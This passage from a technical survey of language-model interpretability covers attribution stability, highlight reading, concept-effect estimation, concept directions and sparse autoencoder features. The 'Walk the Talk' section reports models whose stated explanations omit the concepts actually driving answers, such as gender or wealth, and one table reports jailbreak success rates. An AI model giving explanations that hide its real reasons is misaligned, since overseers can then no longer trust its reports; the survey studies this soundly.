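Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that splitting text too finely would make token-level explanations fail in the same way as the explanation of the photograph, but they haven't tested this on a language model. The noise in $C$ would come mostly from interactions, since a model's probability for a fixed answer has little randomness of its own.

### When correlated words change places

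More runs won't help if equally good models rank the same words differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking of correlated features can't be *faithful*, *stable* and *complete* at once. A faithful ranking agrees with the scores in each trained model, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one orders every pair of features.

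The proof is short. If "superb" and "9/10" usually occur in the same reviews, one trained model can rely more on "superb" and another, equally accurate, more on "9/10". A complete ranking has to put one of these terms first. A stable ranking uses the same order for both models, so it contradicts one model's scores and isn't faithful.

Correlated features change places in an importance ranking only if they are also about equally important. In data on breast tumours, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In a set of loan records, the correlated features differed clearly in importance, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs.

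Their evidence from text is preliminary, as they acknowledge. They trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, five times on film-review sentiment and ranked neighbouring tokens by the attention they received. For 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, the order changed more than 10% of the time. The order of "not" and "bad" changed 40% of the time, but with five models this presumably means that two ranked them differently from the other three. Attention weights also lack some of the properties that the paper's more detailed results require.

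The theorem allows a stable and faithful ranking if correlated features are left tied. Caraker and colleagues get such ties by averaging scores over many retrained models. Treating "not bad" as one phrase has a similar effect, because the ranking no longer has to order "not" and "bad". But correlated words may be far apart. If "superb" is in the first sentence of a review and "9/10" is in the last, dividing the text into sentences means the ranking has to order two correlated sentences instead of two correlated words. This may be one reason sentences weren't consistently more stable than tokens across Zafar and colleagues' retrained models.

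The result matters most for general claims, such as which words a type of classifier relies on. An auditor explaining one deployed model doesn't need a ranking that stays the same after retraining, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for that model.

### How people read highlights

Most tools display word scores as coloured highlights, with stronger colours for higher scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether people read these colours correctly. They showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with words highlighted in random strengths of colour, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model. Since the colour represents the word's importance, nothing else about the word should affect the rating.

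Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they rose because longer words have a larger coloured area. Word length also had a significant effect when they repeated the study with German sentences and a fact-checking task, and again with real Integrated Gradients scores in English. In German, the effect levelled off at around 15 letters.

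In both studies that used random colours, people also gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. In the first study, they gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that they were partly judging what they themselves would find important. One participant gave a coloured full stop 3 out of 7, commenting that it was unclear why it would be important. This is a problem for anyone looking for a model's shortcuts, because a shortcut is often a cue that a person wouldn't expect to matter.

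Showing the scores as bar charts removed the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues tested only single words, but if the size of the coloured area causes this effect, highlights that mix whole sentences with single words, as MExGen's can, may be even easier to misread. Showing scores as bars of equal width would be a sensible precaution.

People's impressions of faithfulness aren't a reliable substitute for measuring it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners to compare explanations of the same summaries. In a comparison of two ways to measure changes in the output, 57% thought text similarity gave the more faithful explanation, and 35% chose the model's log-probabilities. In the automated tests, however, explanations based on log-probabilities had performed best across different measures.

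Zafar and colleagues compared token and sentence highlights by asking people to label film reviews as positive or negative, and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some participants saw no highlights, while others saw the top tokens or the top sentences highlighted, up to about 10% of the text in either case.

| Highlights | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Average time on Wikipedia |
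|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 2,292 seconds |
| Tokens | 80% | 61% | 3,134 seconds |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 2,047 seconds |

Zafar and colleagues describe the advantage of sentences over tokens as significant, but their accuracy tests don't support this. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.017 but got 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia. The difference in time on Wikipedia is larger, though times varied widely between participants. On film reviews, people were most accurate with no highlights, so a trial of any highlighting scheme should include a group that sees plain text.

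## Measure the effect of a concept

A concept has no fixed position in a text, so a tool can't highlight or delete it the way it can a word, phrase or sentence. Reviewers can express a score as "3 out of 10", "three stars" or "I'd give it a 3". *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) also includes concepts that a text conveys only implicitly. A review can convey a low opinion of the acting by describing the audience laughing at a death scene, though no single word conveys that opinion.

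To measure a concept's effect, an analyst therefore works with many texts at once.

1. Define the concept and the values it can take. "States a score" needs a rule for cases such as "a solid B-plus".
2. Label a sample of texts by whether they contain the concept, and with which value.
3. Edit each text so that only the concept changes, either by giving it another value or by removing it.
4. Run the model on both versions and average the change in its output.

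If $x_i$ is an original text, $x_i'$ its edited version and $F$ the model's output, the average effect over $n$ texts is

$$\bar{\Delta}_C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[F(x_i)-F(x_i')\bigr].$$

If the edit removes the concept, a text that never contained it stays the same and adds zero to the sum. The average change over all texts is then the share of texts with the concept multiplied by the average change for those texts.

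Suppose three phrasings of a score each occur in 2% of film reviews, no review contains more than one of them, and each shifts the classifier's output by 2. The word "great" occurs in 20% of reviews and shifts the output by 0.5. The table gives only the size of each shift, not its direction.

| Unit | Share of reviews | Shift where present | Average over all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 out of 10" | 2% | 2 | 0.04 |
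| "three stars" | 2% | 2 | 0.04 |
| "I'd give it a 3" | 2% | 2 | 0.04 |
| "great" | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| States a score, in any of the three phrasings | 6% | 2 | 0.12 |

An analyst who ranks phrasings one by one puts "great" first and might never look at scores. The concept ranks above "great" because it combines the three phrasings.

This reversal depends on averaging over all reviews. Among only the reviews that contain the unit, each phrasing already shifts the output by 2, compared with 0.5 for "great". Averaging over all reviews suits a question about the classifier's behaviour across a whole site, while averaging over only those that contain the unit suits a question about what happens to a reviewer who states a score. The comparison is also lopsided, because it combines different wordings of a score but not of praise. Comparing one concept with another would be fairer. If "wonderful"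 and "superb" each occurred in a further 5% of reviews and also shifted the output by 0.5, the concept "praise" would average 0.15 and rank first again.

### Editing the texts

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) applied this procedure to restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 real reviews, each time trying to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive or negative, or to remove it. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could become a review with terrible lobster, or one that doesn't mention the food. Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The resulting dataset contains 15,089 texts.

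Because people rated both versions, Abraham and colleagues could compare human responses with those of a classifier, here a BERT model trained to predict the star ratings.

| Aspect | People: negative to positive | BERT: negative to positive | BERT: positive to not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.90 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | −0.50 |
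| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.23 |

The classifier ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, but service and ambiance affect it more than they affect people. The last column shows how much the type of edit matters. Removing praise for the food has less than half the effect of turning a complaint into praise. Similarly, deleting a film's rating flipped far fewer predictions than inverting it.

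Edited texts are expensive, so several methods try to estimate concept effects without them. CEBaB tests these estimates against measured effects, and a very simple method did best overall. In place of an edited review, it finds a real one whose aspects match those the edit would have had, then takes the difference between the model's outputs on that review and the original. The comparison was uneven, though, since some of the other methods had no information about which way the concept would change.

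### What else changes with the concept

An edit should change only the concept. In CEBaB, the majority label matched the intended label for 99% of the edits, and the comparisons use only pairs of texts whose labels differ in one aspect. But workers often had to rewrite a large part of the review, and aspect labels wouldn't capture a change in length or tone. One control is to rewrite the same texts just as heavily without changing the concept. If the output changes as much as it did when the concept changed, the rewriting may account for the effect.

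It is harder to decide whether an edit should also change the concept's consequences. For example, gender may affect a job applicant's work history. An analyst could change only the words that reveal gender, which tests whether the model reacts to gender itself. The analyst could also change the work history to what it would have been if the applicant's gender were different. This edit also counts the influence that passes through work history, which causal researchers call a *mediator*. A *confounder* affects both the concept and something else in the text that the model may use, so an edit must leave it unchanged.

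Toker and colleagues built three sets of texts in which these relations are known exactly: interviews with nurses about violence at work, forum posts about symptoms, and job applicants' personal statements. For each set, equations assign values to at least eight concepts, and GPT-4o turns the values into a text of about 300 words, following a template and a description of the writer. To change a concept, they give it a new value, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and writer.

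They then tested how well various methods estimate these effects. One of their measures checks whether a method correctly orders the effects of two concept changes, where guessing would score about 0.5. Edits by a language model scored 0.49. The best method scored 0.74, and again it worked by finding a similar existing text with the desired value. On CEBaB, edits by language models had beaten this kind of matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because CEBaB used human edits as the standard of comparison, and language models imitate human editing well.

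Their own benchmark probably gives matching an advantage, since the matched texts come from the same equations, templates and GPT-4o prompts as the correct answers. Writing a text from scratch can also change wording unrelated to the concept. The safest conclusion is that an editing method's score depends heavily on which consequences the benchmark requires the edit to include.

In the same data, a concept's effect can differ between tasks. On job applications, GPT-4o was less sensitive to race, gender and age than the models trained on the data, which Toker and colleagues attribute to safety training. But in the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than any of the other four models. An auditor who tested only job applications would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the interviews.

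### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Models usually explain their answers by citing concepts, such as a candidate's age or experience. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) checked whether these concepts are the ones that affect the model's answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

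To do this for a whole dataset, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, suggest other values, and write edited questions that replace or remove each concept. They sampled 50 answers to every version. If $Y$ is the model's answer, $c$ is the concept's current value and $V'$ is the set of alternative values, the concept's effect on question $x$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr).$$

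$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of answers has changed. It is never negative, so it gives the size of an effect but not its direction. A statistical model reduces noise by pooling the results for similar concepts across questions. Matton and colleagues then calculated how often the explanations cite each concept, and defined faithfulness as the correlation between these citation rates and the effects.

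One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined because the situation was ambiguous. Its explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. They conclude that the mention of social status contributed to the refusal, probably because of safety training.

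Swapping the men's wealth showed that GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was the rich one. An analyst who used only one type of edit would have missed either the refusals or the bias.

| Model | Faithfulness on social-bias questions (90% interval) | Faithfulness on medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
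| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

GPT-3.5 has the highest score on both sets, but each set had only 30 questions and the intervals overlap widely, so the ranking is weak evidence. All three models are also old now. The individual cases are more convincing. On a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32).

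Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and they suggest editing several concepts together. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing only one may not change the model's answer, as with the lawyer in Palm Coast. GPT-4o also made some mistakes when listing and editing concepts, so a person should read a sample of the edits.

### Finding a direction for the concept

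A concept can also be found in the model's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called TCAV, which was first used on image classifiers. An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, along with random pictures. About 30 examples can be enough. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer, and the direction $v_C$ perpendicular to the boundary between them represents the concept.

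The next step tests whether the output responds to that direction. If $a(x)$ is the activation for input $x$ and $h_k$ is the score for class $k$ computed from it, the sensitivity is

$$S_C(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class for which $S_C(x)$ is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures. The TCAV score doesn't measure how much the zebra score would rise, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets a 1.

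Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This rules out meaningless directions, but the remaining ones can still be misleading. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits. For related concepts, they suggest training the classifier on one concept against another, such as stripes against dots, so that the direction captures the difference between them.

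As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out, a classifier can also read a concept perfectly from the activations even if the model never uses it. TCAV partly addresses this problem, because the sensitivity is zero if the output doesn't respond to the concept's direction. But that direction may combine the concept with something else.

Suppose reviews that state a score also tend to be long, and a model has two activations, the first tracking length and the second tracking whether the review states a score. The output rises with the first and doesn't depend on the second, so its gradient is (1, 0). If the learned direction for "states a score" is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.6 for every review and the TCAV score is 1, even though stating a score has no effect on the output. Removing the score from the reviews while keeping their length the same would reveal the mistake,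 because the output wouldn't change. The analyst could also choose counterexamples of the same length as the examples, so that length doesn't help separate them.

A related test is to erase the concept from the activations and let the rest of the model run. Toker and colleagues tried this with LEACE, an erasure method, on the posts about symptoms. LEACE's estimates had an average error of 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method.

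### Building the model around named concepts

The company Guide Labs avoids searching for concepts afterwards by training a model to use them from the start. This is Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* whose output scores divide exactly into contributions. For each output token $y$, the score is

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,K_i^{\top}W_y+\sum_j u_j\,U_j^{\top}W_y+\varepsilon^{\top}W_y.$$

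Here $k_i$ is how active named concept $i$ is (from 0 to 1), $K_i$ is the concept's learned direction, and $W_y$ contains the output weights for the token. The second sum covers unnamed concepts, which the model forms by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder.

Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then merged the tags into a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. A smaller model used this library to label the training text in chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Each label marks a concept as present somewhere in the chunk without identifying the token. Training rewards the model for detecting the concept at any token in the chunk, so Guide Labs sums each concept's contributions over a chunk when explaining an output.

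These contributions measure something different from the edits above. If Steerling-8B read the film review and wrote "negative", they would show which concepts were active as it wrote that word, but not whether "3 out of 10" had activated them. To find that out, an analyst would still have to edit the review or trace the activation back to the input.

After instruction training, named and unnamed concepts together made up 89% of the total size of the contributions, up from 85% after the first stage of training. This figure doesn't separate named concepts from unnamed ones, which are three times as numerous. Guide Labs could have reached 100% by removing the remainder, but in a small-scale comparison this reduced performance too much. A high percentage therefore shows that the remainder is small, not that a person could understand the other 89%.

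A label can also be incomplete. If the concept Guide Labs calls "sports" also carries information about gender, its contribution is numerically correct, but its name describes only part of what it does. Guide Labs calls this *concept leakage*. To limit it, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during the first stage of training, so that the rest of the model couldn't learn to rely on extra information in those activations.

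One way to test a concept is to strengthen it and see whether the text changes accordingly. Near the end of the first stage, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. After they trained the model to respond to such pushes, the average rating for how clearly the concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. This test can show that a concept's direction influences the output as its name suggests, but not that the model relied on the concept for an earlier answer.

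### When a "concept" is a word

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) uses "concept" differently, to mean a content word selected from the prompt, such as a noun or verb. Its method, ConceptX, selects these words and checks how many links each has in ConceptNet, a large database of related terms. It then estimates each word's importance from random combinations of the selected words, in the style of Shapley values.

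These units are still words at particular positions. ConceptX doesn't combine "3 out of 10" with "three stars", so it can't produce the reversal in the film-review example. It also selects words by part of speech and leaves out numerals, so "3" and "10" would get no score.

ConceptX differs from ordinary word attribution in two other ways. It can replace a removed word with a neutral one or an antonym, which keeps the sentence grammatical. It also measures how similar in meaning the new answer is to a target, which may be the original answer, another text or a quality such as "harmful". Both features would work equally well if every word in the prompt were a unit.

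Amara and colleagues compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP, which scores all tokens. The version of ConceptX that simply deletes words is the closest to TokenSHAP, so comparing those two best indicates what selecting content words contributes. In two of the tests, they removed the highest-scoring word. The first test measured how far this shifted the sentiment of a film-review sentence, and the second measured how often prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training still succeeded.

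| Word removed | Sentiment shift, Gemma 3 4B | Sentiment shift, Mistral 7B | Successful attacks, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.3% |
| Random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP's choice | 0.333 | 0.236 | 31.2% |
| ConceptX's choice | 0.281 | 0.247 | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o mini's choice | 0.417 | 0.417 | 23.3% |

Selecting content words helped against the attacks, made little difference to sentiment with Mistral, and did worse than TokenSHAP with Gemma. Amara and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to the model's reliance on words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX leaves out, and they acknowledge that ConceptX can therefore miss negation.

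Asking GPT-4o mini to name the responsible word worked better than either method in all three columns. But in the sentiment test, a separate classifier judged the edited sentences, so a method can score well by finding words that carry sentiment in general, whether or not Gemma or Mistral relied on them. For the attacks, removing a random content word would be a fairer baseline than removing a random token, because many tokens are words like "the" that hardly affect the request.

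In a third test, the prompts ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases, and TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this gap arises because ConceptX ranks only content words, so its list is shorter. In a 20-word prompt with 8 content words, a random ranking would put the gender word in the top two 10% of the time if it included all words and 25% of the time if it included only content words. The rest suggests that ignoring function words helps when the cause is known to be a content word.

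### Missing concepts and wrong labels

Every method that starts from a list of concepts can overlook one that isn't on the list. CEBaB's four aspects don't include price. If expensive restaurants also tend to have good service, a method that compares different reviews may attribute the effect of price to service. Editing a review to change the service while keeping the price the same avoids this error, but it still doesn't reveal that price matters.

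One way to check whether a list of concepts is complete is to predict the model's output from those concepts alone. ConceptSHAP, one of the methods tested on CEBaB, assigns credit only after the list passes such a test. A poor prediction means the list is missing something or the concepts combine in a way the predictor can't capture. A good prediction is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the predictor could use service as a proxy for price if price were missing. Matton and colleagues reduce the risk of missing a concept by writing a new list for every question, and Steerling-8B does so by including unnamed concepts and a remainder. Features found without labels can also suggest concepts to add.

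A method can miss important concepts even when it has a complete list to choose from. Toker and colleagues compared each method's top three concepts with the true top three for several combinations of model and task. All the concepts were available to every method, but each method missed at least one of the true top three in at least one combination.

Labelling errors can change a ranking even when the edits are perfect. Suppose the labellers in the invented example overlook one in five of the reviews that state a score. The concept's share falls from 6% to 4.8% and its average effect from 0.12 to 0.096, which puts it below "great" again. CEBaB reduces this risk by using five labels per text. Guide Labs used a looser standard, counting a label as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance to the passage. In a separate study, people rated how well names fitted the words most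 typical of a concept. They gave the library's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This supports the choice of names, but a well-named concept can still be attached to the wrong passages.

An analyst can estimate the error by having someone carefully relabel a random sample. If the original labellers found 80% of the scores, dividing 0.096 by 0.8 brings the average back to 0.12. This correction assumes that the overlooked scores affect the classifier as much as the others, but they may not, since an unusual phrasing that a person overlooks could easily be one the classifier has never learned.

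## Use learned features and test what they respond to

A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to list as concepts. But a feature may be a poor explanatory unit, or a good one that has been mislabeled.

### How an SAE produces a feature

At each layer, a language model holds a list of activations $x$ for every token. An SAE rewrites this list in three steps.

1. The *encoder* gives every feature a score. It multiplies the activations by that feature's weights and adds a constant.
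2. A *selection rule* sets most of the scores to zero. ReLU, the simplest rule, removes only negative scores, while TopK keeps the $k$ highest. What remains is the feature's activation, $f_i(x)$.
3. The *decoder* stores a direction $d_i$ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over a large amount of text to minimize

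$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes active features, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the second penalty. A TopK SAE doesn't need the second term because its selection rule already limits how many features are active. Neither term measures whether a person can interpret a feature or whether the feature affects the model's answer.

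*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An explanation that lists only features leaves out the variance that the reconstructions missed.

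To label a feature, an analyst usually collects the texts on which it is most active and asks a language model what they have in common. The analyst then checks whether the description predicts the feature's activations on new text. This check is uninformative unless the new text includes cases that activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither, so it would almost never reveal that a label mentioning only Socrates is incomplete.

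Feature activations are computed for each token, so a claim about a whole text needs a rule for combining them, just as a word score needs a rule for combining token scores. Suppose a text has 64 tokens. Feature A has an activation of 8 on one token and 0 on the rest, and feature B has an activation of 1 on every token. The maximum gives A a score of 8 and B a score of 1, but the mean gives A 0.125 and B 1. The maximum suits something a text mentions once, such as a film's rating, but it also allows a single word to determine the score of the whole text.

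### Dictionary size

Before training an SAE, the analyst chooses its number of features, or *dictionary size*. Of three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones, a pattern called *feature splitting*. If an analyst asks which feature matters most for a text about San Francisco, the credit can go mostly to one feature in the smallest SAE but may be divided among several in the largest.

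Larger dictionaries also add features with no counterpart in smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found features for earthquakes in the two larger SAEs but not in the smallest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a separate feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens takes about a billion features that ever activate. The absence of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. The model may also represent the concept through a combination of features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

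The penalty on active features can also produce misleading units. Suppose "US city" and "New York" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text mentions New York. If each feature points along its own direction, both have an activation of 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the "New York" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the model's activations without the "US city" feature. Its activation is then $\sqrt{2}$, the length of the sum, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$.

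The "US city" feature then stays at zero on New York but is still active on other cities. Researchers call this *absorption*, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses much the same example. Absorption can mislead attribution because removing the "US city" feature while the model processes a text about New York would change nothing. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the fact that New York is a US city.

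The same saving encourages an SAE to merge independent concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two.

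Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units. Working mainly with GPT-2, they added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Features that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while features that worsened it repeated information already there. They found many of both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the larger SAE's decoder directions. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, so the larger SAE's features were not indivisible.

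"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" recommends trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. An "Einstein" feature is convenient for studying what a model knows about Einstein, even if it can be broken into smaller features. It is a poor unit for testing whether the model treats Einstein and Marie Curie alike because both were scientists.

Choosing a small dictionary doesn't avoid these problems. If an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it can reduce its error by mixing some of one into the feature for the other. Chanin and colleagues call this *hedging*. To measure it, they added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and recorded how far the old features moved along the new directions. A feature that had been mixing in part of another concept should lose that part once the concept has its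 own feature. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, so changing its size reduces one problem but worsens the other.

### Random seeds and random baselines

Training starts from random weights set by a *seed*. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones.

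On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

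Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features mattered less. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstruction, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more.

The unstable features were not just noise, however, because across runs they occupied much the same region of activation space. This region has fewer dimensions than the one covered by stable features. Different runs seem to divide it along different directions. An analyst could therefore treat a group of unstable features as one unit, much as joining "not" and "bad" removes the need to rank them separately. An analyst could also pool the features from several runs and build a new SAE from those that reappear most often. In the paper's experiment, this produced a more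 stable SAE that reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at its random starting values. Replacing the language model's activations with the frozen versions' reconstructions hurt its predictions only modestly more than using reconstructions from fully trained SAEs. A version whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. When a simple classifier used five features to detect a concept, the frozen versions were only 3–8% behind the fully trained SAEs.

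Most of the GPT-2 features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in most other runs. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never match that closely, which suggests that training doesn't leave the directions arbitrary. However, the baselines show that reconstruction and classification scores are weak grounds for trusting a particular feature. Plausible labels are weak grounds too. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights still received plausible automatic explanations.

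### Does the feature stay active when it should?

Reading the texts that activate a feature can't show which relevant texts it misses. To test for such misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured each feature's *sensitivity*, the probability that it is active on text similar to the text that activates it. They gave a language model 15 examples for each feature, but no label for the feature, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity score was the share of these new texts that activated it.

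Tian and colleagues tested features from an SAE with 1 million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They measured each feature's sensitivity, which is the share of new texts resembling its activating examples that also activate it. Of the 1,347 features whose labels predicted activations very well, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts really resembled the examples, people compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with real activating ones. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of genuine activating texts. The true share of well-labelled features with low sensitivity may be higher than 6%, because the study excluded rare features and those that needed a long context.

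Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million. But dictionary size isn't always the cause. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separately varied dictionary size and the number of features allowed to be active, $k$, in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. They measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare features, this share fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, but it stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 at all three dictionary sizes. The share changed far less for common features.

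Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the selection rule. With a large $k$, the cutoff falls among features with nearly equal scores, so a small change in wording can push a feature out of the top $k$. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so tuning the SAE for reconstruction alone would have made its rare features less dependable.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend for the number of active features, with higher sensitivity when more were allowed. The studies used different texts and mostly different selection rules, and the dictionaries that Huang and colleagues tested had at most 12,288 features, so each finding may be correct in its own setting. An analyst is better off measuring sensitivity in the SAE being used than relying on either trend. A low score on paraphrases isn't always a fault, because a feature that represents a particular wording should switch off when the wording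 changes.

### The atomic interpretable unit proposal

These tests measure separate faults, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* asks what they are collectively for. Its answer is that an SAE should provide *atomic interpretable units*, basic units to which an explanation can assign credit without dividing them further. It derives five requirements:

- no two features represent the same concept
- every concept has a feature
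- no feature mixes unrelated concepts
- no feature goes unused
- only a few features are active on any input

The five requirements only make sense once the analyst has chosen a set of concepts and a level of detail. Eleven San Francisco features are redundant if the analyst wants one unit per city, but they may be correct for a study of neighbourhoods. The framework can help compare SAEs once that choice is made. The requirements also do not directly cover whether a feature reappears when an SAE is trained with a different seed.

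An interpretability score that counts every feature equally can be high even when the features that dominate an explanation are unclear. Across the SAEs evaluated in the proposal, which had thousands of features each, the ten most frequently active features made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The features with the largest shares of activation also tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant.

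### Testing "reasoning features"

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim, made in several earlier papers, that certain SAE features represent a model's reasoning. Those earlier papers typically picked the features whose activations differed most between text that contains step-by-step reasoning and other text.

Ma and colleagues began the same way. They took reasoning texts from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and answers to general questions, and other texts from the Pile, a large general text collection. They cut the texts into 64-token pieces and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each piece. They then ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between a feature's average maximum on reasoning texts and on other texts, divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100 for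 each combination of model, layer and dataset.

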